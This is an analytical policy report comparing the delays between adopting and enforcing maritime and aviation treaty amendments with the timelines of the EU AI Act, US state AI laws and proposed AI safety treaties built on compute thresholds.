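Some companies couldn't comply before national law caught up because the rules required official documents. A shipowner can buy a fire extinguisher before the law requires it, but can't issue a seafarer's certificate or the government endorsement that goes with it. However strict inspectors abroad are, the shipowner has to wait for the responsible office to issue these documents.

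### When practice runs ahead of law

Companies seem most likely to comply before their own law changes under four conditions, which AI developers may not all meet.

Companies that comply before national law requires it have assets that must move between countries. A container ship enters ports where other governments have authority over it, whereas a ferry to the Isle of Wight uses only UK ports. The same distinction applies in much of aviation. A foreign regulator can refuse entry to an aircraft, but it has no similar power over another country's air traffic control centre that ignores ICAO's new rules on distress calls.

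There must also be enough outside inspectors with the power to act. Baroness Pidgeon said in Hansard's *Merchant Shipping (Port State Control) Regulations 2026* (2026) that Britain has around 100 inspectors, who check about 1,300 ships a year. They worked under regulations from 2011, which the government replaced in 2026, partly to add conventions that Britain had joined since. Mather told MPs that those conventions already had separate effect in British law, so the practical gap may have been small. The gap would be much larger in a country that had not put the conventions into its law at all.

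Inspectors need to be able to see whether a company complies. One of the 20 fire resolutions required tankers to carry a portable gas meter, and inspectors can ask the crew to show it to them. Another changed the test limits for how much toxic gas a cabin wall may give off in a fire, which inspectors can't check by looking at the wall. They have to trust a certificate and whoever surveyed the ship when it was built.

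Finally, losing access has to cost more than complying. The owner of a cargo ship stuck in port loses money every day and may lose customers. But a small operator whose ships sail only between two countries with lax inspectors loses nothing if the Paris MoU bans them.

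## How do the objection window and the domestic lag add up?

Foreign inspectors can't reach a domestic ferry or an air traffic control centre, so an amended rule has no effect there until the amendment has entered into force internationally and national law is ready. A government can draft its law while the objection window is still open, so the total delay depends heavily on when it starts.

### Eighteen months and 24 months

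Call the time from adoption to entry into force W, the time from adoption to the start of national work s, and the length of that work D. The rule becomes enforceable at W or at s + D, whichever is later:

*months from adoption to an enforceable rule = max(W, s + D)*

*domestic lag = max(0, s + D − W)*

In this example, the wait (W) is 18 months, the shortest that SOLAS allows, and the domestic lag (D) is 24 months, British maritime minister Robert Courts's estimate for a technical instrument.

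| National work starts | s | Rule enforceable after | Domestic lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months before adoption | −6 | 18 months | None |
| At adoption | 0 | 24 months | 6 months |
| When the objection window closes | 12 | 36 months | 18 months |
| At entry into force | 18 | 42 months | 24 months |

The two delays add in full only in the last row. Starting the domestic process at adoption instead of at entry into force saves the shorter of W and D, which is 18 months here. ICAO usually leaves only about eight months between adoption and applicability, so the same early start on an aviation standard can save at most about eight months.

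Governments have little reason to wait, because states hardly ever block an amendment and work that begins at adoption is rarely wasted. To avoid any lag, a ministry has to start as many months before entry into force as its work will take. If an amendment enters into force 18 months after adoption, a ministry that needs 12 months can wait until month six, but one that needs 24 has to begin six months before the vote. Britain's Department for Transport says it now plans this far ahead for some amendments, though it may have to redraft if delegates change the text.

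Average drafting times can be misleading. If half of a ministry's instruments take 12 months and half take 24, the average is 18 months, which equals W, but half of the instruments are still six months late. Finishing the others early does not make up for that delay.

The enforcement lag can also overlap with the other delays. If inspectors need 12 months to prepare, a government that waits for entry into force and then does everything in sequence takes 54 months. A government that starts drafting regulations and training inspectors at adoption could take 24, because inspectors can train from the treaty text while lawyers draft. The 24-month figure is a little optimistic, because inspectors can't learn the penalties until they have been set.

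### Twenty amendments, one drafting team

Ministries have to handle a stream of amendments. If work on one delays the next, a ministry can no longer choose s, because s is then the time an amendment spends in the queue.

The 20 resolutions missing from Britain's fire rules spanned about 17 years, or roughly one every ten months. A single team that dealt with them one at a time, taking 24 months for each, would have finished eight after 17 years. Even if no more arrived, it would finish the twentieth 40 years after it began, and nearly 24 years after IMO adopted that amendment. The ministry would need three such teams to keep up.

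Britain had more capacity than this suggests. Courts's two-year figure is elapsed time, so officials can work on several instruments at once. From 2021 the department completed its 13 overdue instruments at about one every three months. At that pace it could easily have kept up with the fire amendments if it had put them ahead of its other work.

Bundling can stop the queue from growing. Suppose an instrument takes 24 months to prepare however many amendments it covers, and the team starts a new one every 24 months, covering everything IMO has adopted since it started the last one. An amendment waits up to 24 months, then another 24 while the instrument is prepared, so it becomes enforceable between 24 and 48 months after adoption. If W is 18 months, the domestic lag averages 18 months and never exceeds 30. Britain bundled its fire amendments, but had no regular schedule to limit the wait.

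An ambulatory reference reduces D to zero for the amendments it covers. *MIN 704(M) Amendments to SOLAS Chapter II-1* (2023), a British notice to the shipping industry, contains three resolutions on ship construction from three IMO sessions. All three resolutions entered into force on 1 January 2024, and a single regulation made in 2023 gave them legal effect in Britain.

Baroness Taylor told the Lords, according to Hansard, that four of the five responses to the consultation on the fire regulations supported automatic updating but asked the government to discuss changes with operators beforehand. The minister, Baroness Vere, said that if Britain decided to object to an amendment, it would pass further legislation to exempt itself. If that legislation was not in place when the amendment took effect, British law might impose a rule that the government had rejected.

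### Waiting for the slowest state

The arithmetic so far has covered one country. Suppose each state has a 90% chance of having its law ready on time, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are ready is 0.9 raised to the power of the number of states, which is 59% for five states. For 170 states, about as many as IMO audited in its first cycle, it is roughly one in 60 million, even though 153 of them would be ready on time on average. For even a 50% chance that all 170 are ready, each would need a 99.6% chance of being ready on time.

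A 90% chance may also be too high. ICAO found that a third of its members struggle to establish thorough procedures for amending their rules in time. If only two-thirds of states amend their rules on time, the chance that all five do falls to 13%.

The longest delay also grows with the number of states. As a rough model, assume that states are 18 months late on average, and that a state which is still late has the same chance of finishing in any given month. The slowest of five states would then be about three and a half years late on average, and the slowest of 170 more than eight and a half.

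States' delays are not independent, however. EU countries share one set of aviation regulations, so when the EU updates them late, all its members are late. An amendment that needs new equipment can delay every country at once. Shared causes like these make it more likely that every state is on time, but also that a large group is late. In the extreme case where all 170 states depend on the same piece of work, the chance that all are ready is 90%, the same as for a single state.

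Whether the slowest state matters depends on what the rule is for. When an aircraft in distress crosses from one country's airspace into another's, controllers on both sides need to know whom to contact, so one late state can leave a gap in coordination. A late state also matters if companies can move there to avoid the rule, or if other governments refuse to enforce it until every state does.

For cargo ships, the slowest state often makes little difference, because port inspections can make up for a late flag State if the states with the busiest ports are ready. Similarly, if only a few countries have companies that do the regulated work, the other 165 can be late without much effect. An AI treaty could be in this position if a handful of states host all the leading developers, but even with five states, there is a 41% chance that at least one is late.

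### One date every four years

The calculations so far treat W as fixed, but treaty bodies can lengthen it to give their members more time. IMO does this for SOLAS with its four-year cycle. Under guidance IMO approved in 2014, amendments normally enter into force together every four years, on 1 January 2020, 2024, 2028 and so on. An amendment that IMO adopts less than 18 months before one of these dates has to wait for the next.

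An amendment adopted at the end of June 2018 could enter into force in 18 months. One adopted a few days later would normally wait 66 months, until January 2024. If adoptions are spread evenly over the cycle, the average wait is 42 months.

Actual waits vary in much the same way. A change to a ship construction rule that IMO adopted in November 2020 entered into force in January 2024, about 38 months later. A June 2025 amendment on pilot transfer arrangements, the ladders and other gear that pilots use to board ships, has to wait 30 months. The latest group of amendments narrowly met the 1 July 2026 cut-off for entry into force in 2028. *IMO MSC 111 Meeting summary* (2026), from LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's ship register, was published that June. Anything IMO has adopted since the cut-off will normally wait until January 2032.

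IMO leaves some ways around the cycle. The codes on dangerous goods and solid bulk cargoes follow their own timetables. For other amendments, the guidance gives two examples of exceptional circumstances:

- A serious accident or near miss has happened, similar incidents are likely to affect much of the world's fleet, and SOLAS has no adequate rule to prevent them.
- Another international body has changed its rules, and SOLAS cannot adapt to the change within the cycle.

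At least one group of amendments has entered into force between the usual dates. According to the *MSC 107 Summary Report* (2023) by DNV, a Norwegian classification society, the new rules on lifting appliances and the ban on PFOS in firefighting foam were due to take effect on 1 January 2026. Under the normal cycle, amendments adopted in June 2023 would have taken effect in 2028. Each change may have qualified for an exception, since lifting accidents had killed people and another treaty already restricted PFOS. Alternatively, IMO may apply the cycle loosely.

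IMO sometimes encourages governments to implement amendments before they enter into force. It issued *Voluntary early implementation of the amendments to SOLAS regulation II-1/12* (2020) a month after adopting the construction rule, and *Voluntary early implementation of the amendments to SOLAS regulation V/23* (2025) for the boarding gear. This lets willing states act before W, which the formula assumes they do not, but it does not speed up the others.

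### How often may ICAO change its standards?

ICAO links its restraint to national law explicitly. Resolution A39-22, its Assembly's policy on making standards, calls for "a high degree of stability" in them so that states can keep their national regulations stable. The American working paper of 2022 for ICAO reprints the resolution, which sets these main limits:

- The Council should make only amendments that are significant for safety, regularity or efficiency, and editorial changes only if they are essential.
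- It may amend each annex no more than once per calendar year.
- Applicability dates must give states enough time to implement the change.
- Successive common applicability dates should be at least six months apart whenever practicable.

States should also have at least three months to comment on a proposal before the Council adopts it, though the Council can skip this consultation if the matter is urgent. W starts at adoption, so it excludes the consultation period. A well-organised ministry can use that period to begin work early, which makes s negative.

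The yearly limit applies to each annex separately, so the Council can still adopt many amendments in a year. In early 2020 it adopted 15 sets. A small aviation authority could therefore receive more than one set a month on average, even if no annex changed twice in the year.

Resolution A39-22 still appears to be in force, since no title in ICAO's *Resolutions adopted by the Assembly* (2022) or ICAO's *Resolutions adopted by the Assembly* (2025) suggests a replacement. The 2025 Assembly renewed its general policies on air navigation, but according to ICAO's *Report of the Technical Commission on Agenda Item 24* (2025), the agreed change concerned human performance, such as information overload on the flight deck. It did not affect how often ICAO may amend its standards.

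The 2025 Assembly also considered the Global Air Navigation Plan, ICAO's long-term strategy for air traffic systems. Peru wanted longer gaps between updates so that states would have time to revise their national plans. According to ICAO's *Report of the Technical Commission* (2025), the Assembly's Technical Commission agreed to extend the cycle to six years. The plan is a strategy rather than a set of binding standards, but here too the international body agreed to slow down because national governments could not keep up.

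Another paper submitted to ICAO's 2022 Assembly suggested phased applicability dates, with checkpoints for testing, certification and delivery. With checkpoints, governments and manufacturers would at least learn of a delay before the final date, while they still had time to respond.

### Who pays for the extra time?

The backlog arithmetic is the best argument for a slow cycle. If IMO had released the 20 fire resolutions every four years, they would have reached Britain in four or five batches. A team that needed 24 months for each batch would have had two years to spare before the next. A small country with one maritime lawyer might keep up with that schedule, but not with an amendment every ten months.

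Companies also benefit from predictable dates. The International Air Transport Association argues that airlines are ultimately responsible for complying with new equipment rules and are the most exposed to delays earlier in the chain, according to African Pilot's *High expectations for 42nd ICAO Assembly*. Fewer, better-planned changes also give shipyards and training colleges more time to prepare.

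As a result, safety rules take effect later. The table compares the shortest SOLAS wait with the average wait under the four-year cycle, again assuming that adoptions are spread evenly.

| How the state updates its law | Enforceable after, with W always 18 months | Enforceable after, on average, under the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulatory reference | 18 months | 42 months |
| 24 months of work, starting at adoption | 24 months | About 42 months |
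| 24 months of work, starting at entry into force | 42 months | 66 months |

Under the cycle, a state that needs 24 months to change its law and starts at adoption would have no domestic lag for seven out of eight amendments. Its record would look much better, but its ships would have to comply about 18 months later on average than before. The delay would be even longer for a state with an ambulatory reference, because its law would have been ready after 18 months.

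The slowest state also may not use the extra time well. If its ministry always starts at entry into force, a longer W postpones the work and leaves the domestic lag at 24 months. Britain nearly did this with the maritime labour amendments, opening its consultation only days before they took effect. A longer wait helps governments that start promptly but are short of lawyers, but does little for those that only respond to deadlines.

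The slow cycle therefore makes most sense when many states have to write new regulations for each amendment and start on them promptly. As more states adopt ambulatory references, the slow cycle helps less but delays amendments just as much. The IMO could then shorten it, although shipyards and inspectors would still need notice.

Emergency exceptions reduce the delay, but IMO's accident exception applies only after a serious accident or near miss. If engineers foresee a danger that has not yet caused either, the rule to prevent it may be delayed by up to five and a half years.

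## How quickly have AI rules already agreed become enforceable?

No treaty with regularly amended technical rules on AI safety seems to be in force, so the delays in shipping and aviation have no direct counterpart in AI. The evidence is indirect and comes mostly from AI laws whose duties take effect on set dates. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has the fullest record. Because it is a regulation, it became law in every member state without each having to pass its own version, so any delay must have other causes.

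### One convention, one ratification

The nearest thing to an AI safety treaty is a framework convention that the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted on 17 May 2024. It was the first legally binding international treaty on AI, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024).

The Council of Europe's convention on AI has 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. But only the EU has ratified it, on 15 May 2026, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database. The convention enters into force three to four months after its fifth ratification, and three of the five must come from Council of Europe members, as the encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* explains.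 It therefore needs at least four more ratifications, including three from members, since the EU is not one. Even if these all came in October 2026, the convention would not enter into force before 1 February 2027, more than two and a half years after its adoption.

The convention sets general duties, such as managing the risks of AI systems and giving people legal remedies, and has no technical annex. Its amendments take effect only after every party has accepted them, not by tacit acceptance, so it is a poor guide to how quickly a technical amendment could take effect.

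The convention does show how a treaty can reach companies through an existing law. Each party decides how to deal with risks from private companies. When the EU ratified, it declared that it would apply the convention's obligations to companies through the AI Act. The EU should therefore have little or no domestic lag on the duties the act already covers.

### The AI Act, date by date

The EU signed the AI Act on 13 June 2024, according to EUR-Lex, its legal database, and the act entered into force on 1 August. Its duties start in stages. The table includes the changes made by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the act in July 2026.

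| Step | Date | Months after entry into force | Date before the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on the most harmful practices | 2 February 2025 | 6 | Same |
| Duties on general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | 12 | Same |
| Commission can enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | 24 | Same |
| Duties on high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | 40 | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties on high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | 48 | 2 August 2027 |

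General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can perform a wide range of tasks. Only the European Commission can enforce the rules on them. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) explains that for the first year the Commission could not investigate a company, order it to correct anything or fine it. The domestic lag, counted from the day the duties applied, was twelve months. The EU had written this gap into the act, so no government was late.

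Some people took the later date as the real deadline. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) reported that companies had until August 2026 to comply, although the duties applied a year earlier.

Several companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, signed a voluntary code of practice on how to meet the duties before the Commission could fine them. According to Soares, X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. A signature is only a promise, so it is weaker evidence of compliance than the ship inspections that found British vessels mostly followed fire rules.

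The Commission can now evaluate AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). But how long the enforcement lag lasts will depend partly on staff. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when these powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In the 2026 amendment, EU legislators told the Commission to give its AI Office, which enforces these rules, enough permanent staff with technical expertise.

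Politics could also slow enforcement. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Donald Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". Ministries that were late with shipping rules mostly lacked lawyers or had other priorities, whereas an AI regulator may have the staff and legal power to fine a large American company and still hesitate to do so.

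### Nine states out of 27

National authorities enforce most of the act's other rules. By 2 August 2025, each member state had to name at least a market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems on the market and can impose fines, and a notifying authority, which approves the bodies that test certain high-risk systems. States also had to set their penalties by that date, according to Cullen International's *National implementation of the EU AI Act* (2026).

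A week before the deadline, most states were behind schedule, as *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (2025) found. By March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 states, according to Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the appointments, gave this count for 17 June 2026:

- Nine states had named both authorities.
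- Twelve had named one of them, or had announced or proposed their choices.
- Six had named neither: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece.

At least three of the nine states were late. Denmark's law took effect on the day of the deadline, but Italy's followed in October, Slovenia's in November and Finland's in January 2026. At most six of the 27 states (22%) therefore met the deadline, well below the roughly two-thirds that ICAO's audits suggested for aviation rules.

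A country that names an authority must also give its officials legal powers to demand documents and impose fines. Some governments can grant these powers without a new act of parliament. Hungary used a government decree and Ireland a statutory instrument. Germany's cabinet did not approve its bill until February 2026, six months after the deadline, and in June both houses of parliament still had to pass it. All 27 states have completed a simpler task under the act, publishing a list of the bodies that protect fundamental rights.

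The missing authorities matter most for rules that already apply. The act's bans took effect in February 2025, but in June 2026, over 16 months later, six states still had no authority to enforce them. This domestic lag is similar to the one to two years that seemed typical for shipping, even though no state had to transpose the bans into national law.

Future amendments to the AI Act should face less of this delay, because a state has to create its authorities only once. In that respect, the act's first two years probably overstate the lag for a treaty amendment under an established system. But most parties to a global treaty would also have to write the rule itself into national law, which may make the lag longer.

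### What the EU did about the delay

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties. It had found in its consultations that delays in naming authorities and testing bodies could jeopardise the start of important parts of the act. The technical standards were also late. They set out in detail how companies can meet the act's broad requirements, such as those on accuracy or human oversight.

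The EU's legislators gave the same two reasons in the final text, which postponed one set of high-risk duties by 16 months and the other by 12. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* (2026) records that the Council of the EU gave its final approval on 29 June 2026. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first set of duties would have applied.

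The postponement covers the whole EU, so Denmark's authority has to wait along with countries that don't have an authority yet. It will shorten the measured domestic lag but delay the protection, as with ICAO's postponed rule on voice recorders. If an AI treaty's members fell behind, its governing body would probably face similar pressure to move the date, and companies that had prepared on time would gain nothing.

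A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. SOLAS treats existing ships similarly. The exemption may matter less for AI, because developers tend to redesign software far more often than owners rebuild ships.

The same regulation also bans AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. This ban applies much sooner, from 2 December 2026, just over four months after entry into force. A ban needs less technical preparation than requirements for accuracy and testing. The amending regulation as a whole took about eight months from proposal to entry into force, half of MARPOL's 16-month minimum from adoption to entry into force. So, at least within the EU, a full legislative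 procedure can be faster than tacit acceptance when the legislators share a deadline.

It also gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for many systems built by the same company, or corporate group, as their underlying model. This should help with the largest developers, because enforcement against them will depend less on the slowest national government.

### A threshold that could change in three months

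One part of the AI Act works much like tacit acceptance. The act puts extra duties, including risk assessment and model evaluation, on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations). Article 51, in the text published by ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend this threshold when necessary to keep up with the technology.

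The Commission does so by *delegated act*, a legal act that it can adopt on its own under powers from the EU's legislators. The procedure has three steps:

1. The Commission consults experts, adopts the new threshold and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments.
2. Either institution can object within three months, and either can extend that period by another three.
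3. If neither objects, the change enters into force. It can do so sooner if both say that they will not object.

An objection by either institution blocks the change for the whole EU, and no member state can opt out on its own. The new number would bind developers directly, and the Commission already has the power to enforce it. The domestic lag could therefore be zero. The wait before the change takes effect is normally three months and at most six, compared with at least 18 months under SOLAS.

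The Commission does not seem to have used this power. In February 2026 a review of the threshold was among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). According to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026), the Commission had still not committed to a change two months later, although experts and EU governments had asked for one. The threshold dates from 2023, and Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass it within months.

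Raising the threshold would keep the extra duties on the few most capable models, while lowering it would catch models that reach dangerous capabilities with less computing power because of better algorithms. Companies want to know in advance which rules will cover them, which is a reason not to change the threshold often.

The Commission has had the power since August 2024 but has adopted nothing in more than two years, so neither the objection window nor national law has caused any of the delay in this case. A count that starts at adoption, like the ones for shipping and aviation, would leave out all of that time.

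### American state laws

US states do not have to wait for international agreement, and a state legislature can set a rule, its penalties and its start date in a single law. On 29 September 2025, California's governor signed a law on the most advanced AI models, and it took effect three months later, on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, about a year after signature. Illinois has allowed more time for the audits in its AI law, which start in 2028.

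Audits need qualified auditors and an agreed method, so a longer lead time for them is reasonable. Publishing a safety plan is easier, particularly for a company that already has one, and the nine-month difference between California and New York looks more like a political choice than a technical need.

These laws resemble only the last stage of a treaty amendment. Counting from signature also leaves out the time spent writing and negotiating them. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, so developers had about 18 months' warning of its general content.

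### Export controls on hacking software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is closer to a treaty that updates technical rules. Its 42 member states agree on lists of weapons and sensitive technologies whose export they will control, and they revise the lists regularly. The commitments are political rather than legal, and each government enacts the changes under its own law when it chooses.

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added software for breaking into computers and equipment for monitoring internet traffic to their export control list. The EU updated its own list by delegated act, which took effect on 31 December 2014, almost 13 months later. The United States published a draft rule in May 2015, but security researchers and technology companies objected that it would restrict ordinary work such as testing networks for weaknesses. The US government went back to the other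 members, who agreed to narrow the wording in 2017. The US rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

This change was unusually contested, so it is weak evidence of the average delay. It is still a useful warning for AI rules, which also have to define software by what it can do. The American government agreed to the text before the people who would have to follow it had tested the definition against their daily work. A quicker procedure for updating national law would not have fixed the wording.

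## How fast could an AI safety treaty change the rules that developers face?

Published proposals for an AI safety treaty are designed to change technical rules much faster than the Wassenaar members did, in one case overnight. But they cover the international decision in much more detail than national law. The same amendment could bind developers three months after the vote or more than four years after it, depending on how well countries prepare.

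### A limit that one official could change overnight

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants governments to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed the higher threshold by mid-2025.

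The draft allows changes at three speeds:

- If waiting would pose a security risk, the head of the treaty's technical body can change a computing threshold immediately. The change lapses after 30 days unless an Executive Council approves it.
- The technical body can propose other technical changes, which any member of the Council can veto.
- Amendments to the treaty's articles take effect as soon as the Council agrees on them by consensus.

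The Council would begin with two members, the United States and China. Other countries could suggest amendments but would have no vote and no objection window.

The draft covers national law in more detail than most proposals do. It requires each country to prohibit training above the limits, make an agency responsible for penalising banned research, and change its statutes where necessary. Countries have 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to register their large clusters of AI chips, but the article on penalties sets no deadline for changing statutes. The draft also doesn't explain how a sudden change to a threshold would immediately become binding on companies.

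Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a milder treaty. Developers could train models above a computing threshold only under close oversight, including audits. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Such institutes have mostly tested models with the developers' agreement, so many would need new legal powers to order a pause.

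They reviewed earlier proposals and found thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, with little agreement on how often to revise them. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, would have the parties review the threshold at least once a year. The researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggested that revisions might be needed as often as "every couple of months".

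The comparison with aviation and shipping owes much to *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), which proposed an international organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. The proposal borrowed from ICAO, IMO and the body that sets standards against money laundering. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary by Trager, Kreps and Harack, explains that a country could fail certification if its rules were too lax or it did not enforce them. Certified countries would refuse to import products containing that country's AI, and might stop selling it specialised chips.

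Certification would penalize lateness in updating national law, whereas IMO cannot fine a government for it. But the comparison has limits. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes how ICAO and IMO combine standards, audits and accident investigation, but concludes that AI governance "cannot simply replicate existing institutional models".

### One threshold, three timetables

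Suppose a treaty requires independent tests for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. On 1 January 2027 its members vote to lower the threshold to 10^24, because better algorithms now let smaller training runs produce dangerous models. No AI treaty has a record of such changes, so the periods in this example come from elsewhere:

- **International wait:** 16 months, the minimum under MARPOL, or three months, the minimum under the Chicago Convention and the normal period for changing the EU's own threshold.
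- **National law:** 24 months, the British minister Robert Courts's estimate for a technical shipping instrument, or eight months, the time the EU took to amend its AI Act in 2026.
- **Preparing the regulator:** 12 months, the gap between the start of the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models and the Commission's power to enforce them.

The last figure is the weakest because EU legislators chose that gap without measuring how long the staff needed. The table shows the number of months from the vote to an enforceable rule.

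| | 16-month wait, 24 months for the law | 3-month wait, 24 months for the law | 3-month wait, 8 months for the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| National work starts after entry into force, and the regulator prepares last | 52 | 39 | 23 |
| Law and regulator both start at adoption | 24 | 24 | 12 |
| Law updates itself and the regulator is ready | 16 | 3 | 3 |

On the slowest timetable, the lower threshold reaches developers in May 2031. On the fastest, it reaches them in April 2027.

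Shortening the international wait from 16 months to three would make no difference to a country that starts changing its law at adoption and needs 24 months to finish, because 24 months is longer than either wait. Shortening the objection window without also addressing national law would mostly help countries whose law incorporates amendments automatically. It would also help countries that start late, but they would still take more than three years.

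An existing regulator may need little preparation for a lower threshold, apart from adding staff to handle more models. If it needs no preparation, the slowest total falls to 40 months. A new required test is harder to prepare for, since someone has to design it, run it securely and decide what counts as a failure, so 12 months could be too short.

### What the delay does to the threshold

A computation threshold becomes less effective while governments prepare to apply it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, cutting the threshold tenfold offsets about 25 months of progress.

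| Months from the vote until the rule is enforceable | A run of 10^24 operations then matches, at the time of the vote, a run of |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 12 | 3 × 10^24 |
| 24 | 9 × 10^24 |
| 52 | 1.2 × 10^26 |

After 24 months, the new threshold gives little more protection than the old one gave on the day of the vote. After 52 months, developers can train, without tests, models that would have needed more than ten times the *old* threshold when the members voted.

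Progress is unlikely to be this smooth. By the same estimates, one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, provided about two years' worth of improvement. A treaty could also slow the decline, and MIRI's draft restricts research on algorithms largely to do this.

The length of the tasks that AI models can complete is a second measure of their progress. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a software task must take a human before a model fails at it half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The length therefore doubled about every five months. If governments had adopted an amendment when GPT-4 came out and taken 39 months to enforce it, they would have finished in June 2026, after the task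 length had grown from four minutes to 12 hours.

The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a range of five to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks. Across that range, the doubling time since GPT-4 is between three and a half and six months. A newer model, Claude Mythos, reached 16 hours. But Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the chart covers only software. The tasks are also tidier than most office work. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real research tasks AI could handle inside OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend implied.

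The newest evidence suggests that progress has sped up in at least one company. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and reported on 5 November 2026 that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR thought the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to three times, and attributed most of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in its own research. If the rate has doubled, models would improve as much during a 24-month delay as they previously would have in 48 months.

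Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. METR warned that its measure favours tasks that are easy to verify and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Naam's data and METR's are compatible, since a company's models can improve quickly on well-defined tasks while still failing at messy projects. A treaty's members would have to decide which kind of progress their threshold should track.

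### Could Washington and Beijing move in time?

The American precedents in MIRI's draft show that Congress passes laws to carry out treaties, but also that it can be slow to do so. One precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act, which Congress passed in October 1998. The convention had entered into force about 18 months earlier, in April 1997, just after the Senate approved it.

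China's central government, the State Council, issued its main regulations on controlled chemicals in December 1995, 16 months before the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force. This shows that a government can legislate before a treaty requires it to, though two dates from the 1990s don't prove that China is generally faster.

For later amendments, both countries would need a law that lets officials change the threshold. In the United States, the methyl bromide ruling makes it risky to give a treaty body's decisions direct legal force, and agencies can't adopt future versions of an outside document by reference. Congress could avoid both problems by making it an offence to train a model above "the current threshold" without the required tests, and ordering the Commerce Department to publish a new figure whenever the treaty changes. An American official would then make every change,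 but would have a duty to follow the treaty.

The Commerce Department would normally have to publish a proposal, consider comments and wait 30 days after issuing the final rule before it took effect. Congress has exempted export controls from most of that procedure. In October 2022 the department released new controls on advanced chips, and some applied the same day. But export law doesn't cover an American company that trains a model in the United States for its own use, so Congress would have to grant a similar power to limit training that quickly.

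A president can also act without Congress, but the result may not last. President Biden's 2023 order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations and let the commerce secretary change it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Even a statute would face lawsuits. Limits on research raise free speech questions, and MIRI's draft suggests that moving privately owned chips to monitored sites might require the government to compensate the owners. A court could suspend the rule while it considered the case.

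China's government can act without waiting for its legislature. Its internet regulator published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, and the final version took effect four months later, on 15 August. China can also change a technical list in a day. Its April 2025 export controls on several rare earth metals took effect the day they were announced.

China's generative AI rules exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China, so they would not cover a secret or purely internal training run. Only the national legislature can create a new crime, although officials can often impose fines and suspend services under existing law. The constitution does not settle whether treaties apply directly, so a clear regulation would be safer than relying on the treaty text.

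Enforcing a new limit would also depend on testing capacity. Scholefield and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that China had no official AI safety institute, though five institutions between them did similar work. China would have to give one of them the authority to fail a model. Outsiders would also find it harder to see when Chinese inspectors began enforcing a new limit than when the government published it.

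### Is the delay fatal, manageable or useful?

People who think treaty amendment is hopelessly slow for AI can point to how often the rules are revised, as well as the delay. If members changed a threshold every two months and a country needed 24 months to write each change into national law, it would be working on 12 amendments at once, most of them already out of date.

Developers could also use the delay to train models before the new rule applies. By MIRI's figures, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need two years for a run of 10^24 operations. At the same efficiency, 10,000 chips could complete a run of 10^25 in about 12 days. A company with that many chips could train about 60 models just under the old threshold during a 24-month delay. An amendment could require tests for those models too, but it could not recall any that the company had already released for anyone to download.

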